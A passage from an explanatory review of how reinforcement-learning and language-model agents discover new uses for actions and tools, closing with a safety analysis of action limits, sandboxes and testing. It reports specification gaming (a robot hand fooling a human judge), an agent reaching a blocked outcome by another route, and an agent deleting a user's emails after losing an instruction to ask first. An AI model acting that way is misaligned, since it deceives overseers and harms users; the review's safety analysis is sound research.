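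Starting near the end makes a long task far easier to learn. In the earlier example of a four-step use, an agent that always started at the beginning succeeded once in 100 million attempts. If a quarter of its episodes start one step from the end, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. Once it can do the last step, it can learn from episodes that start two steps away, and so on. Yin and colleagues saw their agents learn in this order, from the goal backwards, without a curriculum. POET and hide-and-seek also provided stepping stones of this kind, but here the designers supplied them directly.

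The same reward applied to every task. It paid for success, for moving the object closer to its goal and for keeping the gripper near the object, and it penalised jerky or unsafe movements. It didn't say how to move anything, and the agents found some unexpected methods:

- In the drawer task, the robot didn't hold the drawer firmly, although many episodes began with it doing just that. Instead, it repeatedly flipped the drawer over and then pushed it into the cabinet.
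- In the table task, it picked up the leg, pressed it against the table to get a better grip, and then screwed it in.

Both are new uses of actions, but neither is clearly physical tool use. The drawer is the object the robot is trying to move, and the table is a fixed surface, more like a wall that an animal braces itself against.

Yin and colleagues tested how much the variety mattered by narrowing the range of grips from which the robot could start the table task. The narrower the range, the more slowly the robot learned and the less often it succeeded. In a separate comparison, agents trained with fewer simulations running at the same time could finish the task from near the goal but could not do all of it. That second result reflects the amount of experience behind each update rather than its variety, like the batch sizes that hide-and-seek needed.

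Both comparisons measured success rates. It would be more informative to know whether robots with fewer starting grips still pressed the leg against the table. That would show whether the extra variety made robots better at a method they could find anyway or led them to a new one.

Yin and colleagues also compared their robots with robots that trained from fewer kinds of starting state but could learn from 100 successful demonstrations. The demonstrations didn't make up for the narrower range of starting states. Those robots made some progress on easy versions of the tasks but struggled once the object could start in many places. This suggests that a wide range of starting situations can help more than examples of the solution.

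An unexpected method may depend on quirks of the simulator. Yin and colleagues trained camera-based versions of their policies and ran them on a real robot. The robot put a peg into a hole in 85% of attempts and succeeded at the table leg task in 56%. On the drawer task, the success rate fell from 84% in simulation to 15% in reality. Flipping and pushing may rely on details of contact that the simulator models slightly inaccurately, though a difference in how the drawer looks on camera could also explain the drop.

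### SimToolReal: varied objects, supplied uses

Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to handle hammers, brushes, spatulas and other everyday tools. The robot learned to hold and move the tools, but people supplied the uses, so the study is less direct evidence on this question than it may seem.

In training, the simulator generated many different simple objects, each with a handle and a head of random shape, size and weight. The robot earned reward for grasping an object and for moving it to a series of random positions and orientations. The training included no nails, crumbs or whiteboards.

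To use a real tool, the robot needs a video of a person doing the task. Software extracts the tool's path from the video, and the robot moves its own tool along the same path. For hammering, the video shows where to lift the hammer, how to turn it and where to swing it. The robot doesn't observe the nail, so it would presumably make the same swing if someone took the nail away.

Over 120 attempts at 24 tasks, Kedia and colleagues measured the percentage of positions in the video that the tool reached to within 2 centimetres. They didn't measure whether the nail went in or the table got clean, and they acknowledge that following the path doesn't guarantee either.

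To compare narrow and wide training, the team trained six specialists, each on one tool and one path, and tested them in simulation against the general policy.

| Test | Specialist | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist's own tool and path | High | About the same |
| Same tool, new path | Reached only the first few positions, as it lifted the tool | High |
| New tool of the same type, same path | Lowest of all | High |

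The general policy hadn't trained on any of these tools or paths, so its performance would be hard to explain as memorisation. The result is strong evidence that training on varied objects and movements makes handling more general. But people chose the paths for swinging the twelve tools, so the policy didn't find uses for them itself.

The trained policy may have found new uses for the robot's fingers. In one test, the robot had to sweep with a brush that was lying on its side. A comparison method that never changed its grip drove the arm into the table. The trained policy turned the brush within the robot's hand and then swept. The reward specified only the position objects should end up in, so the policy discovered during training that it could use the fingers to turn them. Kedia and colleagues don't report whether a policy trained on fewer kinds of object would have learned this too.

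### Language models and unfamiliar software tool calls

A similar question arises for language models that call software tools. A model trained with one set of programs may later have to use others, or new versions of the same ones.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle such changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,050 examples of simple tasks, such as looking up places and doing calculations. They trained one version to imitate worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, with reward for a correct answer in the right format. Both improved steadily while the programs stayed the same. The team then changed the programs in ways that the training examples did not include.

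Some of the changes test whether a model reads a program's description or just recognises its name. One gives each program a random name. Another keeps a familiar name but adds an instruction not to use the program. A third changes what the program does, from multiplying by 0.5 to multiplying by 0.1. Other changes affect how programs combine. In one, a new program does in one step what used to take several programs, and the model has to notice the shortcut.

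That last test comes closest to measuring whether a model can find a new method, although the description includes what the new program does. The others mostly measure whether it can keep using a known method when the details change.

Both versions did worse after the changes. The version trained by imitating examples tended to stick to memorised names and sequences. The version trained with reinforcement learning relied more on what the programs meant, but was poor at detecting when a task had become impossible.

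This shows that a model can seem to have mastered software tool calls and still depend on the specific programs it trained with. It doesn't show what more varied training would do, because both versions trained in the same artificial environment. The closest thing to such a test is Lv and colleagues' proposed remedy for the imitating version, which adds altered names and faulty responses to its training examples. They report that this makes the model more robust. But this is more like adding layouts than adding kinds of interaction, because it changes how the programs look and how they fail, but not what they do.

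A better experiment would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 software environments, using the same total number of examples for each, and then test them on programs found in none of those environments. It should record which programs a model combines, and in what order, as well as how often it succeeds. Even a positive result might not carry over to physical tools, because a loose slab in XLand, unlike a program, doesn't come with a description of what it is for.

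### A test that would be affordable now

The experiment on physical worlds wouldn't need a laboratory the size of DeepMind. XLand's code isn't public, but Kinetix's is, along with its trained models and an editor for making new levels. Researchers could train three groups of agents for 5 billion steps each:

- The first practises on a fixed set of 100 solvable levels.
- The second practises on the same 100 plus 4,900 rearrangements of their parts, which adds layouts but no new machinery.
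- The third practises on the same 100 plus 4,900 newly generated levels, which adds new machinery as well.

The probes would be hand-made levels in which a loose shape has to serve as a hammer, a wedge, a bridge or a step. Each would have a matching control in which that shape is fixed in place. If the third group used loose shapes in more ways than the second, the cause would be new kinds of interaction, not just more levels.

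Matthews and colleagues needed about nine hours on one graphics processor for every billion steps on medium levels. With five agents in each group, the experiment would take 15 runs of 45 hours, or 675 hours in total. Five agents per group would be enough to detect a large effect, because if variety made no difference, the chance that all five agents in one group would show more uses than all five in another is 1 in 252.

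Kinetix has only one goal, so this design couldn't test whether more varied goals lead to more uses. To test that, researchers would need an environment more like XLand, with many goals and portable objects.

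## Can an agent find new uses without varied training?

An agent can find at least simple new uses for its actions without varied training. A simulated robot that always pursued the same goal learned to push, grasp and lift a block before it had reached that goal once. But the robot never used one object to act on another, and varied training might still help agents find more uses. There is some evidence of tool use from a single survival game, though that game generates a new map for every episode.

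### One goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave each agent one example of the state it had to reach, such as a block lying in a particular bin. The agents received no reward, demonstrations or easier goals. Three of the four tasks used a robot arm, and the other was a spiral maze.

| Task | Random play | Average episodes before the agent's first success |
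|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | No success in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | No success in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Put a peg in a hole | No success in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | No success in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

Luck is a poor explanation for these results. If random play put the lid on the box once in 200,000 episodes on average, it would have about a 5% chance of failing 600,000 episodes in a row and less than a 2% chance of succeeding within 3,197 episodes.

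The agent could improve before its first success because it learned from failed episodes, using a method called contrastive learning. The program takes a state *s* and an action *a* from its records, along with a state *s*<sub>1</sub> that came later in the same episode. It mixes *s*<sub>1</sub> with later states from other records and trains two networks, φ and ψ, to identify the right one. Each network turns its input into a list of 64 numbers, and multiplying the lists together gives a score. The probability that the networks assign to the right answer is

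$$\frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_j)}}.$$

With four candidates and equal scores, this is 25%. If the right state scores 2 and the others score 0, it rises to 71%.

After enough training, the score estimates how strongly an action leads to a state. A score of 2 means the state follows the action about 7.4 times as often as it appears in the records overall. The agent then favours actions with a high score for the goal.

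The curricula in XLand and POET mostly made agents better at things they could already do occasionally. Here, even when the arm knocks the block the wrong way, the networks still learn what happens when the arm hits a block.

In all three robot tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also did things that didn't lead directly to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over. Separate training runs on the block task ended with different methods. One agent pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another lifted it and dropped it gently. A third chose between them depending on where the block started.

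These are new uses for the same few arm and gripper commands, but none is physical tool use. The goals required the robot to move the lid, block and peg themselves, so it wasn't using them to achieve something else.

Although the agent received no reward, its training was also close to using an outcome reward on a task that requires manipulation. A person chose the goal, and Liu and colleagues note that in a world with discrete states, their objective is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal state. The agent still had to find out how to manipulate the object.

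### A designer's easier goals didn't help

Liu and colleagues also trained agents that pursued a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. These agents did considerably worse on all four tasks than agents that pursued only the hard goal. A wider range of goals can therefore slow discovery, at least with this algorithm.

A single task was enough only with a suitable learning algorithm. Other methods rarely reached the goal, including one that received a detailed reward for progress. Only a method that proposed its own intermediate goals did better, with some success in the spiral maze.

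The successful agents got some variety from their own experience. They always pursued the hard goal while acting, but the policy updates also trained them to reach other states they had recorded. Performance fell when the updates used only the hard goal. So the agents benefited from training on many goals, which no designer had to supply.

### Why does chasing an unreached goal help?

Before the agent first succeeds, the records contain no example of an action that led to the goal, so the goal's score should be meaningless. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why the agent still explores effectively.

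They assume that training makes φ(*s*, *a*) match the average ψ of the states that follow. The score for the goal *g* is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right].$$

This has the same form as a sum of discounted rewards, with ψ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)·ψ(*g*) in place of the reward. The agent therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states that its network represents as similar to the goal.

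At first, almost every state resembles the goal, because the network hasn't learned to tell states apart. Suppose that the network represents each state as a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction and an unrelated remainder. Each state then has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.81 to any other state. The shared component doesn't help distinguish the states that the agent has visited, so training shrinks it. If it falls to 0.1, each visited state has a similarity of 0.1 to the goal and 0.01 to any other visited state.

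Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent heads for them. Once it reaches the real goal, training treats that goal as a correct answer for the steps that led there and makes those steps resemble it more. The agent then starts to repeat the route.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what the agent's network represented:

- They gave one patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal. The agent often made a detour into the patch, even in episodes when it also reached the real goal.
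- They gave all the states in one room the opposite representation. The agent avoided that room and found another way to the goal.
- In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they replaced the neural network with a stored list of 16 numbers for each state. The agent still explored well, and the states it visited most became less similar to the goal before its first success and more similar afterwards.
- They then replaced the lists with a separate similarity value for each pair of states. Finding the goal now took about 100 times as much experience.

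The changes to the maze provide strong evidence because they altered the proposed cause and the agent's behaviour changed as predicted. The evidence for robot arms is weaker. In the block task, Bastankhah and colleagues saw the hand move towards regions that resembled the goal, and those regions then stopped resembling it, but they didn't alter the proposed cause to test its effect.

The mechanism doesn't guarantee wide exploration, either. When the goal was unreachable, an agent with stored lists eventually covered the whole four-room maze. But Liu and colleagues' agent, which used neural networks in a different maze, got stuck trying to reach an impossible goal and explored relatively few states.

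A goal can also limit which uses an agent finds. Bastankhah and colleagues enlarged the maze by adding a direction of movement that was irrelevant to reaching the goal. The single-goal agent visited 40% of the enlarged maze, compared with 65% for an agent also rewarded for novelty. Ignoring irrelevant places is efficient for reaching the goal, but the agent could easily miss a use for an object it doesn't need yet. In the robot tasks, exploration also slowed once the agent succeeded reliably, so an agent that had learned to flick the block had little reason to learn to lift it.

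### Tool use without a task reward

An intrinsic reward can keep an agent exploring without giving it a goal. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* introduces a method called C-TeC, which uses much the same pair of networks as single-goal learning. Its reward is

$$r=\|\phi(s,a)-\psi(s_f)\|,$$

the distance between the representation of the current state and action and that of a state *s*<sub>f</sub> that actually followed. The agent earns more when its networks find the future hard to predict. In theory, this favours situations that can lead to many different states that the agent has seen before. In a small test world shaped like a tree, the C-TeC agent stayed near a branching point, while an agent with a reward for distance from its past states went to the end of a branch.

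A simulated humanoid trained with C-TeC learned to escape from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. None of the other exploration methods in the comparison produced this behavior. The humanoid found a new use for its motors in a maze that didn't change between episodes, but this isn't tool use because the humanoid didn't move any object.

Craftax-Classic, part of the *Craftax* (2024) benchmark, includes tools. It follows the design of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Six of Crafter's 22 achievements are for making a pickaxe or sword from wood, stone or iron, and four more, for collecting stone, coal, iron and diamonds, require a pickaxe. Placing a stone or a furnace also requires stone that the player has dug. The other achievements include drinking, eating, sleeping and fighting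 monsters.

Without any task reward, C-TeC achieved more in Craftax-Classic than random play and three established methods:

- Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations, which it detects by how badly one network predicts another's output.
- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards an agent when it predicts the results of its actions badly.
- E3B gives a bonus for states unlike those earlier in the episode.

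In Crafter itself, C-TeC also did better than ETD, the method that rewards distance from past states.

It is harder to tell whether the C-TeC agent used tools more. The comparison adds up the success rates for all achievements, so waking up from sleep counts as much as making an iron pickaxe. Hafner's earlier results show how misleading that total can be. He tested random play, two curiosity methods without a task reward (RND and Plan2Explore), and DreamerV2, which did receive the reward, each with a million steps of practice.

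| Share of episodes with the achievement | Random play | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.8% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 85.7% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 42.7% |
| Collect coal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14.7% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

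Random play averages 2.3 achievements per episode when all 22 rates are added up, compared with 2.1 for Plan2Explore and 1.9 for RND. It scores higher mainly because it woke up so often, but the curious agents made wooden pickaxes roughly ten times as often as random play did. C-TeC's higher total therefore shows broader success in the game, but we'd need the rates for individual achievements to know how much of it came from tools.

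The curious agents' digging was unrewarded tool use in a strict sense, since they received no points for anything in the game, including the pickaxe and stone. But it was rare, and they may not have learned what the pickaxe was for. Plan2Explore collected stone in about one in seven episodes in which it made a pickaxe. Random play made so few pickaxes that, even if it collected stone at the same rate, the table would show 0.0%.

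C-TeC's agent trained for a billion steps, 1,000 times as many as Hafner's agents, and could have learned much more. Its reward may not have directly encouraged long-term preparation, though. In Craftax-Classic, the reward used a discount factor of only 0.3 for future states, so the current state and the next one carried about 91% of the weight. The agent could still plan further ahead to reach high-reward situations, because its policy used a discount factor of 0.99.

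#### Three uses for a stone

In Crafter, the most inventive tool use came from an agent trained with a task reward. Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps and saw it build bridges across lakes, dig shelters, and use stones to close the shelters' entrances and block skeletons' arrows.

The agent used one command, placing a stone, to cross water, to stop an arrow and to keep zombies out. It earned reward for placing the first stone in an episode and for regaining health, and lost reward for losing health. It got no reward specifically for making a bridge, a shield or a door, so all three uses count as unrewarded tool use under the permissive definition. The agent also had no demonstrations or text to copy them from. Hafner gives no counts, so we don't know how often the agent used stones in these ways.

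### How much variety does one environment contain?

Liu and colleagues show that varied training isn't necessary for an agent to find simple action uses. Their robot found several ways to move a block without a designer varying its goals or the physics. Their result doesn't settle whether varied training is necessary for physical tool use.

Crafter is a less convincing counterexample, even though it is a single game, because every episode takes place in a new world with a different arrangement of lakes, caves and forests. An agent that encounters thousands of lakes has many chances to discover bridges. The rules stay the same, but they allow many kinds of interaction. For example, a stone can serve as building material, an obstacle or an ingredient. The results suggest that training under one rich set of rules can be enough, but they don't suggest that training in one fixed world would be.

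The thirteen language-model agents on identical copies of one island also found new techniques. But they already had knowledge from their training text, so the island wasn't their only source of variety.

There is also little evidence that skills learned in one environment carry over to another. Liu and colleagues moved the peg or the lid by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, at the start of an episode or partway through. The single-goal agents usually coped better than the agents trained on a range of goals, especially when the change came at the start. But this tests whether an agent can correct for a small displacement, not use its skills on a new kind of task. C-TeC's Craftax-Classic agent faced new maps, but its tests measured exploration in the environments where it trained.

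*World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) pre-trains agents in one fixed Crafter world and then tests them in random ones. To test whether varied training matters, researchers could add a second group that trains in random worlds from the start, with the same total practice. They could then put both groups in hand-made worlds where food lies across a lake or a skeleton guards a narrow tunnel, and count the uses each group finds for a stone.

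### What makes an agent try something new?

Agents trained with either single-goal learning or C-TeC find new behaviour without an opponent or a designer's list of tasks, but the two methods encourage the agent to do different things.

| What drives discovery | Why the old behaviour stops being enough | When the pressure weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A distant goal | Places the agent has visited look less like the goal | The agent reaches the goal reliably |
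| Novelty or unpredictability | Familiar or predictable situations earn less | With RND, once little is unfamiliar; C-TeC's reward need not fade |
| An opponent | The other side finds a counter-strategy | Neither side can improve |
| A changing set of tasks | New tasks require different behaviour | The generator runs out of tasks that the agent can learn |

A distant goal seems best suited to finding one difficult use, because the agent spends little time on places that look irrelevant. A novelty reward should be better for finding many uses, but an agent can also earn it in ways unrelated to tools. When Bastankhah and colleagues filled one room of their maze with random, uncontrollable noise, the agent with the novelty reward spent two to four times as long there as the single-goal agent. C-TeC explored fully in a separate test with a noisy region, so not every intrinsic reward has this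 problem.

Unlike a fixed goal or novelty, an opponent gives an agent a reason to abandon a method that used to work, as in hide-and-seek. Changing the task can have a similar effect if the new task requires new behaviour.

We can't rank these drives from the published results, because the agents also had different bodies, objects and amounts of practice. Even the hide-and-seek transfer tests, which compared competition with an intrinsic reward in the same simulated world, didn't measure how many uses agents found for a box.

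## Can limiting an agent's actions limit what it does with them?

Restricting an agent's commands limits what it can do only if the restriction makes some outcomes physically impossible, and a short list of commands doesn't guarantee that. Narrow training often keeps an agent from finding unexpected uses for its commands, but this protection is weaker because more practice or a better learning algorithm can remove it.

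The safety argument for restricting agents is that it makes their behavior easier to predict. An agent that can only move, grab and drop things, and has only ever sorted parcels, seems unlikely to surprise anyone. Its designers could list what it might do and check each item, which would be hopeless for an agent with hundreds of commands and experience of millions of worlds.

This argument combines two claims. The first is that an agent's commands limit the outcomes it can reach, and the second is that narrow training keeps it from finding most of those outcomes. They need different evidence because the first depends on the agent's surroundings and the second on how it learned. The parcel sorter may be physically able to prop a fire door open with a parcel even if it never learns to.

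### Sequences and outcomes

Six commands may not sound like many, but over twenty steps an agent can issue them in

$$6^{20} = 3{,}656{,}158{,}440{,}062{,}976 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}$$

different sequences. At a million sequences a second, it would take about 116 years to try them all. It is tempting to conclude that even a very limited agent can do an almost endless number of things, but a great many of those sequences have the same outcome.

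Suppose a player can step in four directions, pick up and put down, and starts in the middle of a large, empty grid. After twenty commands it can be on any of 841 squares, so an average of more than four trillion command sequences end on each square. If there is a box on the starting square, the player and box can be in at most about 700,000 arrangements. If putting the box on a certain square opens a door, the outcomes also include whatever the player can do on the other side. Adding the box or the door doesn't change the number of command sequences, because that number doesn't depend on what is in the room.

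The figure can also be too low. Cloos and colleagues gave the agents on their island six commands, but an agent also chose where to move and the speed and direction of its throws. XLand's six controls allow 2,100 combinations at each step, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>66</sup> sequences of twenty steps. But twenty steps last less than three seconds, so the player can't do much in that time.

Small worlds are much easier to check by outcome than by sequence of commands. A program can try each command from the starting arrangement, record any new arrangements, and repeat this from each of those. With one box and no door, this takes at most about four million checks. The method doesn't work in a world like XLand, where objects can be at any position and angle, because no program can list all the arrangements.

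### What no sequence can do

Training can't make an impossible outcome happen, and the same procedure identifies which outcomes are impossible. Let *S*<sub>k</sub> be the set of arrangements that an agent can reach within *k* steps, *A* its set of commands, and *T*, as before, the simulator's rule for what happens next. Then

$$S_0=\{s_0\},\qquad S_{k+1}=S_k\cup\{s' : T(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \text{for some}\ s\in S_k,\ a\in A\}.$$

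If a harmful arrangement isn't in *S*<sub>k</sub>, the agent can't bring it about within *k* steps, however capable it is.

This supports the case for restricted commands, because removing a command from *A* can't add anything to *S*<sub>k</sub>. But the removal may not rule out the outcome that worries the designer, and it can make a bad outcome more likely. For example, removing a car's brakes doesn't let it reach any new places, but it will make the car crash more often.

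An agent may also reach a blocked outcome by another route. One agent on the island tried to place a ring around its own body, and the command failed. It then put the ring at the spot where agents reappear after falling off the edge, stepped off, and reappeared inside the ring.

Some limits on what an agent can do depend on how others behave, as well as on the agent's own commands. Stooke and colleagues include among XLand's impossible test tasks some that required the agent to get an opponent onto a particular floor. But the agent could learn to do this when the other player wanted to stay near it. This matters outside games too, because people respond to what an agent does. For example, an agent that can only display messages could still get a door unlocked if someone who reads them unlocks it.

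When a hard limit does hold, it can make unpredictable behaviour harmless. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as both narrow and open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that were new even to experts who had studied its earlier play. Its moves were hard to foresee despite its few commands and narrow domain, but they were harmless because it could do little more than choose where to put the next stone.

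### Does narrow training hide the other uses?

The Kinetix agents that never learned to take a run-up, and AdA's failure to push one object with another, show that narrow training can keep an agent from finding a use for its actions. A designer can reasonably take some comfort from this, since an agent is unlikely to rely on a trick it has never found.

But agents with a single task and few actions have also surprised their designers. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples of agents that satisfied the literal wording of an objective without doing what its designers wanted:

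- A robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over.
- A boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It went round in circles, hitting the same ones again and again.
- A robot hand that had to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.
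- A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

These cases refute the strong version of the argument, that an agent with a narrow task and few commands will behave only in foreseeable ways. In the first two, the reward was at fault, and narrowing the domain doesn't guarantee a well-designed reward. But a collection of striking cases can't show how common unforeseen behaviour is, and this one doesn't compare narrow training with varied training.

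The sliding robot exploited a bug in its simulator. Krakovna and colleagues call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction", because the designers had made a wrong assumption about what the robot's movements could do. They suggest that a similar mistake could happen in the real world, where the designers of a traffic management system might assume that the software routing the traffic has no bugs or security holes. Such mistakes also weaken the claim that limiting an agent's commands limits the outcomes it can reach, because a list of reachable outcomes may be wrong if it is based on a wrong model of the world.

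Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. The protection from narrow training can therefore disappear when the designers upgrade the algorithm, even if the task and commands stay the same. It can also disappear with more training. On a selection of hand-written tasks, XLand's general agent earned about 39% of the maximum reward. After about 30 minutes of extra training on each task, it earned 77%, while a new agent trained for the same time earned 9%. These scores show how quickly an agent can improve on a task it initially does badly, though they don't count the uses it finds for its actions.

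#### Narrow training can make an agent careless

Training an agent in a narrow domain may make it more dangerous when it leaves that domain. XLand's agents had never trained with inescapable pits. They couldn't bridge a chasm, which a designer might have welcomed, but they also hadn't learned to avoid one.

It is hard to predict which gaps in training will cause trouble. Pits were a problem for XLand's agents, but changing goals were not, though the agents had never trained on goals that changed during an episode either. When Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through each of 500 tasks, the agent scored almost exactly as well as when it started afresh with the new goal. The researchers think the design of its network made this easy.

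Narrow training therefore protects people best when the agent also works in a narrow domain. A robot that has handled only one part is much safer behind a fence, with only that part in reach, than in a busy warehouse.

### What safety researchers say about open-ended training

Researchers who write about open-ended systems mostly worry about how to predict what the systems will produce. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended system sets only its incentives and surroundings, as a regulator does for an economy, and has much less control over the result than the designer of an ordinary system, who specifies what it should produce.

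Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence mixed on whether people can steer an open-ended system. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the pest. They compare a society that shares all its research with one where a central agency decides what scientists study and whom they tell. They expect central control to slow progress greatly, while complete openness could spread discoveries that people use to do harm. They have "few confident recommendations" for making open-ended search safe.

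In one proposed test, a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because an agent often learns where a limit is by crossing it. On the island, one agent threw the ring gently, then harder, and lost it in the ocean for the rest of the session. The hourly reset made the loss temporary, but a robot that throws something off a roof can't reset its surroundings.

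Hughes and colleagues think that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman AI, but they also call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". They expect the danger to grow as agents train in broader simulations, or act and keep learning in the real world. They also expect POET and AdA to stop producing anything new once they have exhausted their environments. That supports the case for narrow domains, since agents in a small enough world should eventually stop finding new behaviors, but it is hard to know when they have. Hide-and-seek's designers, for example, thought the agents had found everything before the seekers began to ride boxes.

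#### Safety that expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that one round of testing can't show that an open-ended system is safe, because the system keeps changing. They let *h*(*A*) be the harm done by a product *A* of the system, such as a new behaviour, and *M*<sub>t</sub> what an observer has learned by time *t*. The observer's estimate of the risk is then

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t].$$

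If ε is the most risk that people will accept, safety testing fails when there are times *t* < *t*′ < *t*\* such that

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\varepsilon.$$

In other words, something the system produces fairly soon looks safe enough, but something it produces later does not.

Testing could fail in this way, but it won't necessarily, because a new behaviour may be harmless. If no outcome the agent can reach does more harm than ε, the expected harm can't exceed ε either, however new the behaviour. A hard limit on outcomes therefore solves this problem without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

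Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limits on an agent's actions in the real world while better methods of oversight develop. They accept more exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine. They also discuss the objection that constraints might fail or might remove the benefits of open-ended search, and answer that studying the risks early can preserve those benefits.

They also suggest letting an agent explore only near behaviours already known to be safe. Whether this works depends on how one measures "near". The island's mid-jump throw uses almost the same sequence of commands as a throw from the ground but has a very different result. The measure would therefore have to compare outcomes, which the designers find hard to predict.

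Withholding a command from an agent also differs from instructing it about when to use the command, because an agent can lose track of instructions. In a 2026 incident that Sheth and colleagues describe, an agent lost track of an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting a user's emails. If the agent had lacked permission to delete emails, it could have lost track of the instruction without deleting any.

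Cloos and colleagues would limit where an agent explores instead of taking away its commands. They argue that agents should play freely in monitored sandboxes but follow instructions strictly elsewhere, such as when controlling a car on the road or a robot in a factory.

### What could tests show before an agent gets a new actuator?

An actuator is a part through which an agent acts on the world, such as a gripper or a set of wheels. Testing a new actuator by itself isn't enough, because the agent may be able to do much more by combining it with the others. A robot that can climb or carry things, but not both, may be unable to leave a fenced yard. A robot that can do both could put a crate beside the fence and climb out.

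The number of sequences is again a poor measure of the danger. A seventh command increases the number of twenty-step sequences from 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> to about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, but it might add one new outcome, a million or none. In a small, fully specified world, a program can count the new outcomes by comparing the arrangements the agent can reach with and without the command. For a real robot, the comparison covers only what the designers' model includes.

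Repeated trials can limit how often a harmful outcome is likely to occur. If an agent does no harm in 3,000 independent trials, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%. If the agent then does the job 10,000 times a day, the trials are still compatible with about ten harmful outcomes daily. The estimate also applies only to the agent that took the test, in situations like those in the trials. If the agent keeps learning, or people begin to treat it differently, the designers need new trials.

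Ordinary trials are also likely to miss uses that take a long time to find. Only three of the thirteen agents on the island had discovered the mid-jump throw after ten hours, so a ten-hour trial with one of them would have missed it about 77% of the time. It would be better to train copies of the agent in simulation and reward them for the outcome the designers want to rule out. If the copies still can't produce it after long practice, that is much stronger evidence than its absence from normal use. XLand's half hour of extra training suggests that some of these searches would take little time.

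Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in one simulation and testing them in a second, more accurate one to find out whether a result depends on quirks of the simulator. With POET, this could be as simple as changing some physical constants. A use that appears in both simulations is more likely to work in reality. But if neither simulator includes the cable behind the robot, neither will show that the new gripper can pull it out.

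Tests can't rule out unforeseen uses of an actuator by an agent in a world that nobody has modelled completely. A physical limit on the actuator helps because it applies no matter what the agent learns, but it has to prevent the harmful outcome, not just one way of causing it. For example, a gripper too weak to lift a crate can't drop one on someone's foot, but it may still be able to push one off a shelf.
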